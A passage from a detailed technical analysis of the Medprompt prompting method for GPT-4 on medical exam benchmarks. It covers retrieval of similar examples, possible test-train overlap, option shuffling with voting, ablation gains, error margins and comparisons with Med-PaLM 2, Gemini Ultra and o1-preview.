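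*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) found that retrieval did not consistently help. Chai and Zomorrodi ran Medprompt with the nearest examples and with random ones on 36 textbook cases, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to choose tests, diagnoses and treatments at successive stages of a case. With the nearest examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its accuracy at listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. The nearest examples did not reliably beat the random ones.

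Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that very similar examples may leave out other ways of reasoning that the model could use. A simpler explanation is that they had few examples to choose from, since they set aside only about 30% of the cases, or at most 11. Five random cases out of 11 would include about two of the five nearest on average, and even the nearest case might have little in common with the test case. The study provides little evidence about retrieval from thousands of questions, but it suggests that Medprompt helps less when few solved cases are available.

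### Whether retrieval finds near-copies

Retrieval would be much less impressive if the nearest stored question were often a rewording of the test question. The prompt would then contain the answer and an explanation, and GPT-4 would only have to recognise the match. Nori and colleagues warn that a prompt working as a lookup table for a benchmark would do worse on new questions. To guard against designing the method around the test, they set aside a random 20% of each test set until the end. This precaution doesn't address near-copies, because the questions set aside would be as likely as the others to have one in the training set. The paper does not report how similar the MedQA training and test questions are.

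There are reasons to suspect some overlap. MedQA's makers split the questions at random, which can leave similar questions from the same website on both sides of the split. Exam questions also recur. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes questions on Poland's licensing exam that repeat in identical or very similar form in consecutive years.

Checks on other question sets have found widely varying overlap between test and training questions. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) compared test questions from general-knowledge sets with training questions that had similar answers, and reports that between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a duplicate or paraphrase in the training data. Those questions are short, so they are more likely to repeat than a 100-word case. *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned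 Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (2026) reports that 4 of the 125 test questions in MedExpQA, another set of medical exam questions, had exact copies in the pool of training examples. That check ignored only differences in capitalization and spacing, so it would have missed a copy with the patient's age changed.

Some teams look for copies before they train or test a model. The researchers who built *MedMCQA* excluded development and test questions that were more than 90% similar to another question, judging similarity by how many characters would have to change. *Medical Exam Question Answering with Large-scale Reading Comprehension* (2018) reports the same threshold for an older Chinese dataset, also named MedQA but separate from the US questions. For *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), an open medical model, researchers checked the US MedQA questions and removed any training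 question if at least 80% of its eight-word sequences also occurred in the test set. The paper lists 11,450 training questions, which equals MedQA's original training and development sets combined, so if the team counted them after the check, no questions had been removed.

These methods detect copied wording, but a near-copy that matters for Medprompt could be worded differently. Two questions might describe different patients with the same unusual combination of symptoms and offer the same options. Comparing embeddings is a better way to find such pairs. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, removed stored examples whose cosine similarity to a test problem was above 0.90. The nearest remaining examples still averaged 0.84 to 0.87, so the threshold was only slightly above the normal range, and someone would need to read the pairs near it. Medprompt already computes these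 similarities for every test question, so its team could have reported them with almost no extra work.

Near-copies could explain part of the last few points of GPT-4's 90.2% on MedQA, but not most of the score. GPT-4 reached 86.9% with five fixed examples and no retrieval. Adding retrieval and voting raised the score by 3.3 points, a net gain of about 42 questions. Med-PaLM 2 trained on the same questions that Medprompt retrieves from, so it could have benefited from near-copies too. Whether GPT-4 had seen the test questions during pretraining is a separate matter.

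A team can avoid the problem by retrieving from a different source. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models on MedQA but retrieved only explanations from the MedMCQA training set, without the questions or answer options. Running Medprompt with a store like this would better show how much similar examples help when they are unlikely to contain the answer.

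### What the method still needs

Medprompt does not need clinicians to write reasoning, as they did for Med-PaLM. The paper claims more broadly that automated reasoning "removes dependency on special human expertise and medical datasets", but this is only partly true for the MedQA results. The store consists of medical exam questions, and people with medical knowledge wrote both the questions and the answer key. The program needs that key to determine which of GPT-4's explanations to discard.

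The preparation also takes at least one GPT-4 call for each training question, or more than 10,000 for MedQA, but the team does this only once and can reuse the store for any number of new questions. For *Aloe* (2024), an open medical model, researchers saved computing by using random subsets of 20,000 questions. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) expanded the store to 192,084 examples, nearly all the training questions in MedQA and MedMCQA. The examples can come from a different exam than the one the model is taking. When the first Aloe team tested its model on a Spanish exam with no training set, the team retrieved examples from MedMCQA's Indian entrance exams.

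## How shuffling the options and voting settles the answer

Medprompt gives GPT-4 five solved examples in the prompt and has it answer the test question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. It then takes the most common answer. The voting comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The shuffling addresses a separate problem, position bias, which is a model's tendency to favor an option because of where it appears in the list.

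### Position bias

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured it on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) by moving every right answer to the same position. Llama 30B, an open model, scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 60.9% when the right answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

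Much of this effect comes from an option's letter rather than its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-3.5's accuracy for each letter the right answer could have, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points between letters. Scrambling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, only reduced the deviation to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the deviation fell to 1.0. Medprompt's shuffling changes both an option's letter and its place, so it can counter both kinds of bias.

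Nori and colleagues call the bias "less severe" in GPT-4 than in other models, but they did not measure it themselves. The best support for this claim comes from *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023), which used the correct answers to find the best and worst order of options for each question. On MMLU's law questions, GPT-4 scored 66.1% in the original order, 53.4% in the worst orders and 78.2% in the best. InstructGPT's range was twice as wide, from 23.7% to 74.3%. Both ranges exaggerate the problem, since an ordinary test does not pick the worst order for every question. The order seemed to matter mostly when a model was unsure which of its top two or three options was right.

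The evidence on how much option order affects scores on medical questions is mixed. *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) describes a small medical model that chose the last option too often on MedQA and the first too rarely. Shuffling changed the scores of two other small models by up to 4.4 and 5.9 points. But in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average score of DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, by only 0.32 points across six medical tests. The average can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, because a new order helps on some questions and hurts on others.

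Written reasoning may also weaken the bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models have less of it, and that telling a model to think step by step almost always reduces it. Zheng and colleagues had found that this instruction helped GPT-3.5 little. If the newer result holds for GPT-4, Medprompt's shuffling had less bias to correct, because GPT-4 was already writing out its reasoning.

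### Five runs on one question

For each test question, Medprompt works as follows:

1. A program puts the options in a random order and labels them A to D again.
2. GPT-4 receives the five solved examples, the question and the reordered options. It writes a chain of thought and ends with a letter.
3. The program looks up which option had that letter in this run, and records the option.
4. The program repeats these steps until it has five answers, keeping the same examples in the prompt.
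5. The most common of the five answers becomes the final one.

The published algorithm leaves out the third step, but the vote would make no sense without it. It gives the vote itself as:

final answer = mode(A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄, A₅)

Here A₁ is the option chosen in the first run, and so on, and the mode is the most common item in a list. Suppose that the question about the man with a wasted arm and a stiff leg has the options HLA-B8, SOD1, SMN1 and a viral infection. Five invented runs might go like this:

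| Run | A | B | C | D | GPT-4's letter | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HLA-B8 | SOD1 | SMN1 | Virus | B | SOD1 |
| 2 | SMN1 | Virus | SOD1 | HLA-B8 | A | SMN1 |
| 3 | Virus | HLA-B8 | SMN1 | SOD1 | D | SOD1 |
| 4 | SOD1 | SMN1 | HLA-B8 | Virus | A | SOD1 |
| 5 | SMN1 | HLA-B8 | Virus | SOD1 | A | SMN1 |

SOD1 wins by three votes to two. A program that counted letters would choose A, which stood for SMN1 twice and SOD1 once. In these runs, GPT-4 picks SMN1 only when it is listed first. If the options had stayed in the order of run 2, GPT-4 might have given the wrong answer all five times.

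An option can win with two of the five votes if the other three each go to a different option. The votes can also split 2–2–1, and the algorithm has no rule for breaking that tie.

Random orders do not balance the positions exactly. With four options, any given position has a 24% chance of never holding the right answer in five runs. Zheng and colleagues describe a more even method, which rotates the list through four orders so that each option appears once in every position. They average the model's probabilities for each option instead of counting votes, which avoids most ties but requires access to those probabilities.

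### What shuffling adds to a plain vote

In a plain vote, the sampling temperature already makes the chains of thought vary somewhat. Nori and colleagues argue that reordering the options makes them vary more, which should improve the vote even in a model with little position bias. They did not report results for voting without shuffling, so it is unclear how much shuffling added beyond voting alone.

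Bayarri-Planas and colleagues did separate them, using their 8-billion-parameter medical model without retrieved examples. CareQA, in the table below, is a set of questions from a Spanish exam for specialist training.

| Test | 5 votes | 5 votes, shuffled | 20 votes | 20 votes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64.8% | 65.1% | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA | 56.8% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| CareQA | 67.6% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
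| MMLU medical subjects | 73.7% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 77.5% |

Shuffling the options raised the score every time. Without it, going from 5 votes to 20 made almost no difference on three of the four tests, probably because the model kept favoring the same options. But with 5 votes, the number Medprompt uses, shuffling added only about three correct answers on MedQA.

*Medmarks* found that the order of the options also affects some newer models, even leading ones. It ran most of its multiple-choice tests three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. On one small test, it also repeated runs in the same order, and Grok 4's score varied less than when the options were shuffled.

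Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried a shuffled vote on GPT-4 three months before Medprompt, using ten random orders of the answer options. It added between 0 and 2 points on their five tests, compared with 1 to 8 points for InstructGPT. None of the tests was medical, but voting later had a similar effect on GPT-4's MedQA score.

### Why five votes did not help more

With retrieved examples and its own reasoning, GPT-4 scored 88.4% on MedQA from a single run. Suppose that each run had an 88.4% chance of being right on every question, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is then, with p = 0.884:

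p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.540 + 0.354 + 0.093 = 0.987

The three terms are the chances of exactly five, four and three right answers, and the multipliers 5 and 10 count the ways to choose which runs are wrong. The vote would score about 98.7%, or slightly more because two votes are sometimes enough to win, and would leave about 17 wrong answers in the whole test. A single run of GPT-4 got 148 questions wrong. Voting actually reduced that to about 125, a score of 90.2%, so it removed 23 errors instead of about 131.

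The calculation fails because it treats all questions as equally hard. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, compares two extreme cases with the same single-run accuracy. If a model has the same chance on every question, and that chance is above one half, voting helps. If it always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. GPT-4's results are much closer to the second case. The invented split below reproduces both of its scores:

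| GPT-4's chance of being right in one run | Questions | Right after one run | Right after five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,008 |
| 70% | 167 | 117 | 140 |
| 0% | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions | 1,273 | 1,125 (88.4%) | 1,148 (90.2%) |

Many other splits would fit as well, so the table doesn't show how many questions GPT-4 was certain to miss, but it does show how voting can gain so little when only a minority of questions are in doubt. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues describe voting as a way to reduce variance. It can correct an error GPT-4 makes in two runs out of five, but if GPT-4 hasn't learned that SOD1 mutations cause ALS, it will probably get a question about that wrong however the options are ordered.

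Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose that GPT-4 has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and chooses the same wrong option the rest of the time. The right answer then wins a five-run vote only 32% of the time. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over three wrong options, the right answer is the most likely choice in each run and wins about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

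More votes don't always raise accuracy. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) includes an experiment with an artificial mixture of easy questions, which the model got right 85% of the time, and hard ones, which it got right 10% of the time. When 60% of the questions were easy, accuracy rose steadily with more votes. When only 40% were easy, it fell at first and then recovered.

Nori and colleagues tried 11 votes on MedQA and increased the number of examples from 5 to 20. GPT-4 scored 90.6%, answering about five more questions correctly than with the standard settings. Some of that small gain may have come from the extra examples.

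### Five calls against 44

Ensemble refinement, which has the model reread its earlier attempts, takes 44 calls per question, almost nine times as many as Medprompt. It is also slower, because the last 33 calls can't start until the first 11 finish. Medprompt's five calls can all run at once. A team that cared more about cost than speed could run them one at a time and stop as soon as three answers agreed, since the remaining votes couldn't change the result.

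The count of five excludes the calls used to prepare the solved examples. GPT-4 had to write reasoning for 10,178 training questions, or eight calls for each of the 1,273 test questions, which raises Medprompt's total from 5 calls per question to 13. The team also had GPT-4 answer reordered versions of the training questions, but the paper does not give the number of versions. With five orders per training question, the total would be about 45, about the same as for ensemble refinement.

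The one-off calls on the training questions matter less outside a benchmark. Spread over 100,000 new questions, even running each training question with its options in five orders would add only about half a call per new question. The figure of 44 also leaves out the one-off fine-tuning of Med-PaLM 2. For a system in regular use, 5 against 44 is therefore a fair comparison of the number of calls, though not of their length or price.

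The unified Med-PaLM 2 scored 85.4% using the 44 calls. The exam-only variant scored 86.5% and may have used fewer, since Singhal and colleagues do not specify its prompting method.

### Answers without options

A patient's question normally comes without a list of options. Medprompt could still retrieve examples and have GPT-4 write its reasoning, but there would be no options to shuffle. A simple vote would also fail, because two free-text answers can give the same advice in different words. Nori and colleagues suggest two replacements for the vote but tested neither.

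One is to convert each answer into a vector with an embedding model and choose the answer closest to all the others. If similarity is the measure, the program would pick the answer aᵢ with the highest total:

total for aᵢ = sum of similarity(aᵢ, aⱼ) over every other answer aⱼ

An answer that disagreed with the rest would usually get a low total. But embeddings reflect the whole text, so two explanations that differ only in naming SOD1 or SMN1 could have very similar vectors, although only one is right. The program might then choose the most typical wording instead of the most common conclusion.

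The other suggestion is to put all the answers into a new prompt and ask GPT-4 to select the most likely one. GPT-4 could then detect that two answers differ in a single important word. But it would again be choosing from an ordered list, which could bring back position bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka saw similar order effects when models ranked documents. A team could shuffle the answers and ask several times, but this would require more calls.

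Singhal and colleagues also suggest using ensemble refinement for long answers but did not try it. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues later built OpenMedQA, a version of MedQA that asks for free-text answers, and found that models did significantly worse on it than on the multiple-choice questions.

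## What the method scored and how much each part added

With Medprompt, GPT-4 matched or beat Med-PaLM 2's best published score on all nine multiple-choice tests in MultiMedQA. The table combines the November 2023 results from Nori and colleagues with the five-example scores from their March study.

| Test | Questions | Med-PaLM 2, best score | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, Medprompt | Medprompt's lead over Med-PaLM 2, in questions |
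|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% | 47 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% | 284 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 1 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 265 | 88.7% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 19 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 100 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 6 |
| MMLU anatomy | 135 | 84.4% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 7 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 0 |
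| MMLU college biology | 144 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 3 |
| MMLU college medicine | 173 | 83.2% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 10 |

GPT-4 tied with Med-PaLM 2 on professional medicine and led by only one question out of 500 on PubMedQA, so the Medprompt paper's claim that it "outperforms all other models on every benchmark" is not quite right. If the two models' scores are treated as coming from separate sets of questions, only the leads on MedQA, MedMCQA and clinical knowledge are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the lead on medical genetics is borderline.

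Medprompt used the same settings on every test, while Med-PaLM 2's scores are the best of several prompting methods. For PubMedQA, college biology and college medicine, the paper's five-example column mistakenly lists GPT-4's zero-shot scores from March, which were 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than the five-example scores given here.

Medprompt's reduction in errors compared with Med-PaLM 2 varied widely between tests. Errors fell by 27% on MedQA (from a rate of 13.5% to 9.8%), by 63% on clinical knowledge (from 30 wrong answers to 11), by about 25% on MedMCQA, and by 1% on PubMedQA. In their 2024 paper, Nori and colleagues say that Medprompt can cut MedQA errors by "nearly 50%", but that figure only makes sense as a comparison with GPT-4's own score on simple prompts.

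### The steps from 81.7% to 90.2%

The team measured what each part of Medprompt contributed by starting with a plain question and adding the parts one at a time. The Medprompt paper gives some of the gains in its text, and Microsoft's blog post *The Power of Prompting* (28 November 2023) gives the score at every step.

| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain in points | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
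| Question only (zero-shot) | 81.7% | | |
| With five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 | 28 |
| With chain of thought | 87.3% | 3.4 | 43 |
| With the nearest examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 | 14 |
| With five shuffled votes | 90.2% | 1.8 | 23 |

The larger settings, with 20 examples and 11 votes, brought the score to 90.6%.

The paper's text divides the gains slightly differently, attributing 3.4 points to chain of thought and 2.2 points each to "few-shot prompting" and voting. The 2.2 points for few-shot prompting match the gain from adding five random examples, so they exclude the benefit of choosing similar examples, which was Medprompt's change to few-shot prompting. That change added 1.1 points, which the text doesn't mention.

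The 2.2 points for voting don't match the standard method's results either. Five votes raised GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 90.2%, a gain of 1.8 points. The 2.2 figure does match the rise from 88.4% to 90.6%. If it comes from that comparison, it also includes the effect of using 20 examples instead of five.

Chain of thought raised the score the most, but the gain may depend on who wrote the reasoning. In the earlier comparison of clinicians' explanations with GPT-4's own, the model scored 83.8% with the clinicians', about the same as with five random examples without reasoning. If both experiments used the same version of GPT-4, the clinicians' reasoning added nothing, and the whole 3.4-point gain depended on GPT-4 writing the reasoning itself.

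At 87.3%, GPT-4 was already 0.8 points ahead of Med-PaLM 2, and retrieval and voting widened the lead to 3.7.

### How the order affects the credit

The gain from each part depends on what is already in the prompt. Retrieval came after chain of thought, so it could only help with questions that GPT-4 still got wrong after writing out its reasoning. If retrieval had come first, it might have corrected some of the answers now credited to chain of thought. Two parts can also help each other. A similar example may be more useful if it comes with an explanation, and voting may work better when the model reasons differently each time.

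Nori and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their order subjective and say that Shapley values would be a sounder way to share out the credit. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For Medprompt, the calculation would go as follows:

1. List every order in which the parts could be added.
2. For each order, record how much the score rises when a given part is added.
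3. Average these gains to get that part's Shapley value.

Starting from five random examples, there are three parts to add: chain of thought, retrieval and voting. They can be added in six orders, which involve eight different combinations. The team reported scores for four of these. The other four scores in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Parts added to five random examples | Score | Source |
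|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Reported |
| Chain of thought | 87.3% | Reported |
| Retrieval | 85.9% | Invented |
| Voting | 84.9% | Invented |
| Chain of thought and retrieval | 88.4% | Reported |
| Chain of thought and voting | 89.6% | Invented |
| Retrieval and voting | 87.0% | Invented |
| All three | 90.2% | Reported |

Retrieval comes first in two of the six orders and adds 2.0 points each time. It adds 1.1 points when it comes after chain of thought alone, and 2.1 when it comes after voting alone. In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average:

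(2.0 + 2.0 + 1.1 + 2.1 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 1.4

By the same method, chain of thought accounts for 3.4 points and voting for 1.5. Together with retrieval's 1.4, they make up the full 6.3-point gain from 83.9% to 90.2%. The ranking stays the same in this example, but retrieval and voting are almost equal, and different values for the four missing scores could put retrieval ahead of voting.

The team left testing the remaining combinations of parts for future work because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parts. With only three parts, however, that means four more tests. Three of them involve voting, so the total would be about 20,000 calls to GPT-4, roughly twice the minimum needed to write reasoning for the MedQA training questions.

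### Which gains are larger than chance

A score on 1,273 questions is an estimate of how well GPT-4 would do on all questions of this kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a score of 90.2% is √(0.902 × 0.098 / 1,273), or 0.83 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points mentioned earlier.

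The difference between two scores has its own margin of error. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, this margin would be larger than that of either score alone, because it would combine the uncertainty in both. Medprompt's steps were all tested on the same questions. If those questions happen to be unusually hard, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference. Miller recommends comparing the results question by question for this reason.

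The Medprompt paper gives only total scores, so readers can't make that comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same tests and found that the standard error of the difference between two scores is usually about the same as that of a single score. The last column below applies this rule to the lower of the two scores as a rough substitute.

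| Change to the prompt | Gain in points | Margin if the questions were different | Margin by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five random examples | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Adding chain of thought | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Choosing the nearest examples | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Adding five shuffled votes | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Using 20 examples and 11 votes | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Only chain of thought produced a gain clearly larger than the margin on either measure. The gains from random examples and voting are close to the margin under Wang's rule, and those from retrieval and the larger settings are well within it. The total gain of 8.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

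Wang's rule may be too strict here, because two prompts for one model probably agree on more questions than two different models do. Retrieval produced a net gain of 14 questions, and whether that is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The gain would just pass the usual test if 32 questions improved and 18 got worse, but not if 60 improved and 46 got worse.

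Random variation alone could easily change more than 50 results. In the hypothetical split used earlier to explain the voting scores, GPT-4 had a 70% chance of answering each of 167 questions correctly. Two runs with the same prompt would then differ on about 70 of them, so the MedQA result is weak evidence that retrieval helped GPT-4. The test with Yi 34B is better evidence for retrieval in general, since the nearest examples raised that model's score on all four sets.

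Running each prompt several times and averaging the scores would have removed some of this variation. In their 2024 study of a newer model, Nori and colleagues ran each prompt three times on MedQA and reported how much the scores varied. But Wang points out that repeated runs on the same questions don't show how much the result depends on which questions are in the test.

### The newer version of GPT-4

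The difference between 81.4% and 90.2% reflects a newer model as well as a better prompt. The 81.4% in the Medprompt paper's main comparison came from the first release of GPT-4. Nori and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the original Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo, a version OpenAI released in November 2023. The Medprompt paper calls its model GPT-4, the same name the team used in March.

The step-by-step scores make it possible to estimate the two effects separately:

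| Prompt | GPT-4 in March | GPT-4 in November | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.9% | 81.7% | 2.8 |
| Five random examples | 81.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| Medprompt | Not reported | 90.2% | |

The total gain over a prompt with five examples is 8.8 points, of which about 2.5 came with the newer model and 6.3 from the rest of Medprompt. The gain over a prompt with only the question is 11.3 points, of which 2.8 came with the newer model and 8.5 from prompting. Prompting accounts for roughly three-quarters of the improvement in both cases.

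This estimate assumes that the team ran the simple prompts again on the newer model, which the paper doesn't make clear. It describes the first scores in the series as prior work from the March study, but 81.7% and 83.9% don't appear among that study's MedQA results. The team most likely reused the March prompts with GPT-4 Turbo. A different draw of random examples could also account for part of the 2.5 points.

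The two low scores are easy to confuse. The 81.4% is from the older model with five examples, and the 81.7% is apparently from the newer model with none. The 81.7% appears in Microsoft's blog post as "GPT-4 (Simple Prompt)", while the paper's main table uses the 81.4%. The paper's claim of a "9 absolute point gain" fits either score after rounding.

The paper gives no simple-prompt scores from the newer model for the other eight tests, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-4's 12.7-point improvement on college medicine, for instance, came from Medprompt.

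None of these studies reported running Medprompt on the March model. If prompting had added the same 6.3 points to that model's five-example score, it would have reached 87.7%. That would still beat Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, but by about 15 questions instead of 47, and a lead that small could be chance.

The Microsoft team did not change GPT-4's weights or train it on medical questions, but OpenAI had changed the model between March and November. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check whether the newer version had learned from more medical text.

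### The questions set aside

Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each test, which let them check whether Medprompt worked as well on new questions as on those they had used to design it.

GPT-4 averaged 90.6% on the questions the team had used to develop the prompt and 91.3% on those it had set aside. GPT-4 did better on the set-aside questions in six of the nine tests. If the team had fitted the prompt closely to the development questions, scores should have been lower on the set-aside ones.

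The check could have missed a one-point drop in accuracy on unseen questions, because the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The averages appear to give each test equal weight, since combining them in an 80:20 ratio gives 90.7%, almost exactly the plain average of the nine Medprompt scores. If so, two-thirds of each average depends on the six small MMLU tests, which had only about 220 unseen questions between them. Medical genetics had 20, so one wrong answer changed its score by five points.

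Medprompt also had few settings that the team could have fitted to the test. It has no medical instructions, and it used the same number of examples and votes for every question set. Together with the held-out scores, this makes heavy overfitting unlikely. The held-out scores don't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the questions during training, since OpenAI could have collected the held-out questions along with the rest.

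### Exams in law, accounting and other fields

If Medprompt helps GPT-4 with exams in general, it should raise scores outside medicine too. To test this, the team tried the finished method on six other MMLU subjects: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, professional accounting, professional law and professional psychology. They also used two sets of practice questions for the NCLEX, the licensing exam for registered nurses in the United States.

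On these eight sets, Medprompt scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a zero-shot prompt, compared with a reported gain of 7.1 points on the nine medical sets. The similarity suggests that most of the benefit is not specific to medicine, although the nursing questions are close to that field.

The 7.1-point gain reported for medicine may be wrong. Averaged over the nine tests, Medprompt scored 7.9 points higher than the zero-shot results in the March study. It scored 7.1 points higher than the paper's "5 shot" column, which mixes five-example and zero-shot results. The reported figure may come from that column, or from zero-shot scores for the newer model that happened to give the same gain. Even at 7.9 points, the gain in medicine would be similar to the gain elsewhere.

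The test that added Medprompt's parts one at a time covered only MedQA, so the average gain of 7.3 points doesn't show which part helped in each field. Retrieval might help little in philosophy but a lot in accounting, where many questions use the same kind of calculation.

### The full MMLU benchmark

On 12 December 2023, two weeks after the Medprompt paper, Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reported results on all 57 MMLU subjects. Google had just published a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, its new general model, and Microsoft wanted to see whether GPT-4 could beat it.

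| Model and prompt | Score on the full MMLU |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, five examples | 86.4% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt with 5 votes | 89.1% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt with 20 votes | 89.56% |
| Gemini Ultra, chain of thought with 32 samples | 90.04% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt+ | 90.10% |

Standard Medprompt added 2.7 points to the five-example score, compared with 6.3 on MedQA. This suggests the method helps less across a broad range of subjects than the 7.3-point gain implies, though that gain was measured from the lower starting point of zero-shot prompts. Quadrupling the number of votes added less than half a point, similar to the small gain from larger settings on MedQA.

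In Medprompt+, GPT-4 answers each question using both the original method and a simpler prompt. A further procedure, partly controlled by GPT-4, then decides on the final answer. This procedure also uses the probabilities that GPT-4 assigns to the candidate answers. OpenAI did not make these probabilities public at the time, so outside researchers could not have repeated the result.

GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra by 0.06 points, or about eight of roughly 14,000 questions. The margin of error for one score near 90% on a test of this size is about 0.5 points, so the two models effectively tied. Microsoft moved to Medprompt+ after the original method fell short of Google's score, and it did not report a held-out check like the one for the medical tests. Microsoft also reported that GPT-4 without Medprompt outscored Gemini Ultra on six other benchmarks that Google had used, covering mathematics, programming,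 reading and reasoning.

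## The same prompting on other models

In November 2024, Nori and colleagues revisited Medprompt with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o was a cheaper successor to GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the original 90.2% score. OpenAI had trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to reason through a problem before replying. Users are charged for this reasoning, although OpenAI hides it from them.

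On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 84.4% when it received only the question and about 92% with Medprompt. This gain of nearly eight points is close to GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5, so the method worked about as well on the newer model. But o1-preview scored 96.0%, apparently without Medprompt.

| Test | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
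| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| MMLU anatomy | 88.2% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 97.4% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 95.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| MMLU college medicine | 85.6% | 89.0% | 90.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt outscored o1-preview only on clinical knowledge, by about six questions out of 265. On the official USMLE practice material, o1-preview beat the original GPT-4 by 7 to 11 points on five of the six sets. On the sixth, the Step 3 self-assessment, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview all scored about 81%. Something in the questions may be limiting all three scores, such as pictures that the text doesn't describe.

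The "zero-shot" label on o1-preview's 96.0% may be wrong. In their cost analysis, Nori and colleagues report a score of about 96% from voting over five runs. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, who took the 96.0% from that study, attribute it to a tailored prompt with voting. If o1-preview scored 96.0% in a single run with a plain prompt, voting can have added only about half a point, yet Nori and colleagues report a "meaningful boost" from voting on every dataset. The single-run score was probably somewhat lower. Nori and colleagues do state that o1-preview beat GPT-4 with Medprompt even without special prompting.

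### Testing the parts on o1-preview

OpenAI fixed o1-preview's temperature at 1.0, so the same prompt could produce different answers. Nori and colleagues therefore ran each prompt three times and reported the average and standard deviation. They separately tested examples, a tailored instruction and voting.

Putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered the MedQA score, a drop the team calls significant. On the other datasets, examples mostly made no difference or lowered the score. The team suggests that several similar examples "may have confused the model", and cites OpenAI's advice that too much retrieved context can make answers worse. This explanation is conjecture, since nobody outside OpenAI could read the model's reasoning to see how the examples affected it.

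The format of the examples is another possible cause. The published template has the solved examples first, then the test question, then the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, but it does not show whether the examples included any reasoning. If they gave only an answer letter, they showed an immediate reply to o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to think first. Each of Medprompt's examples on GPT-4 included a full explanation, so the o1-preview result may not apply to examples of that kind.

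The tailored instruction helped slightly. It described the exam, listed subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, and told the model to think deeply and reply with only a letter. The test can't separate the effect of describing the exam from that of asking for more thought.

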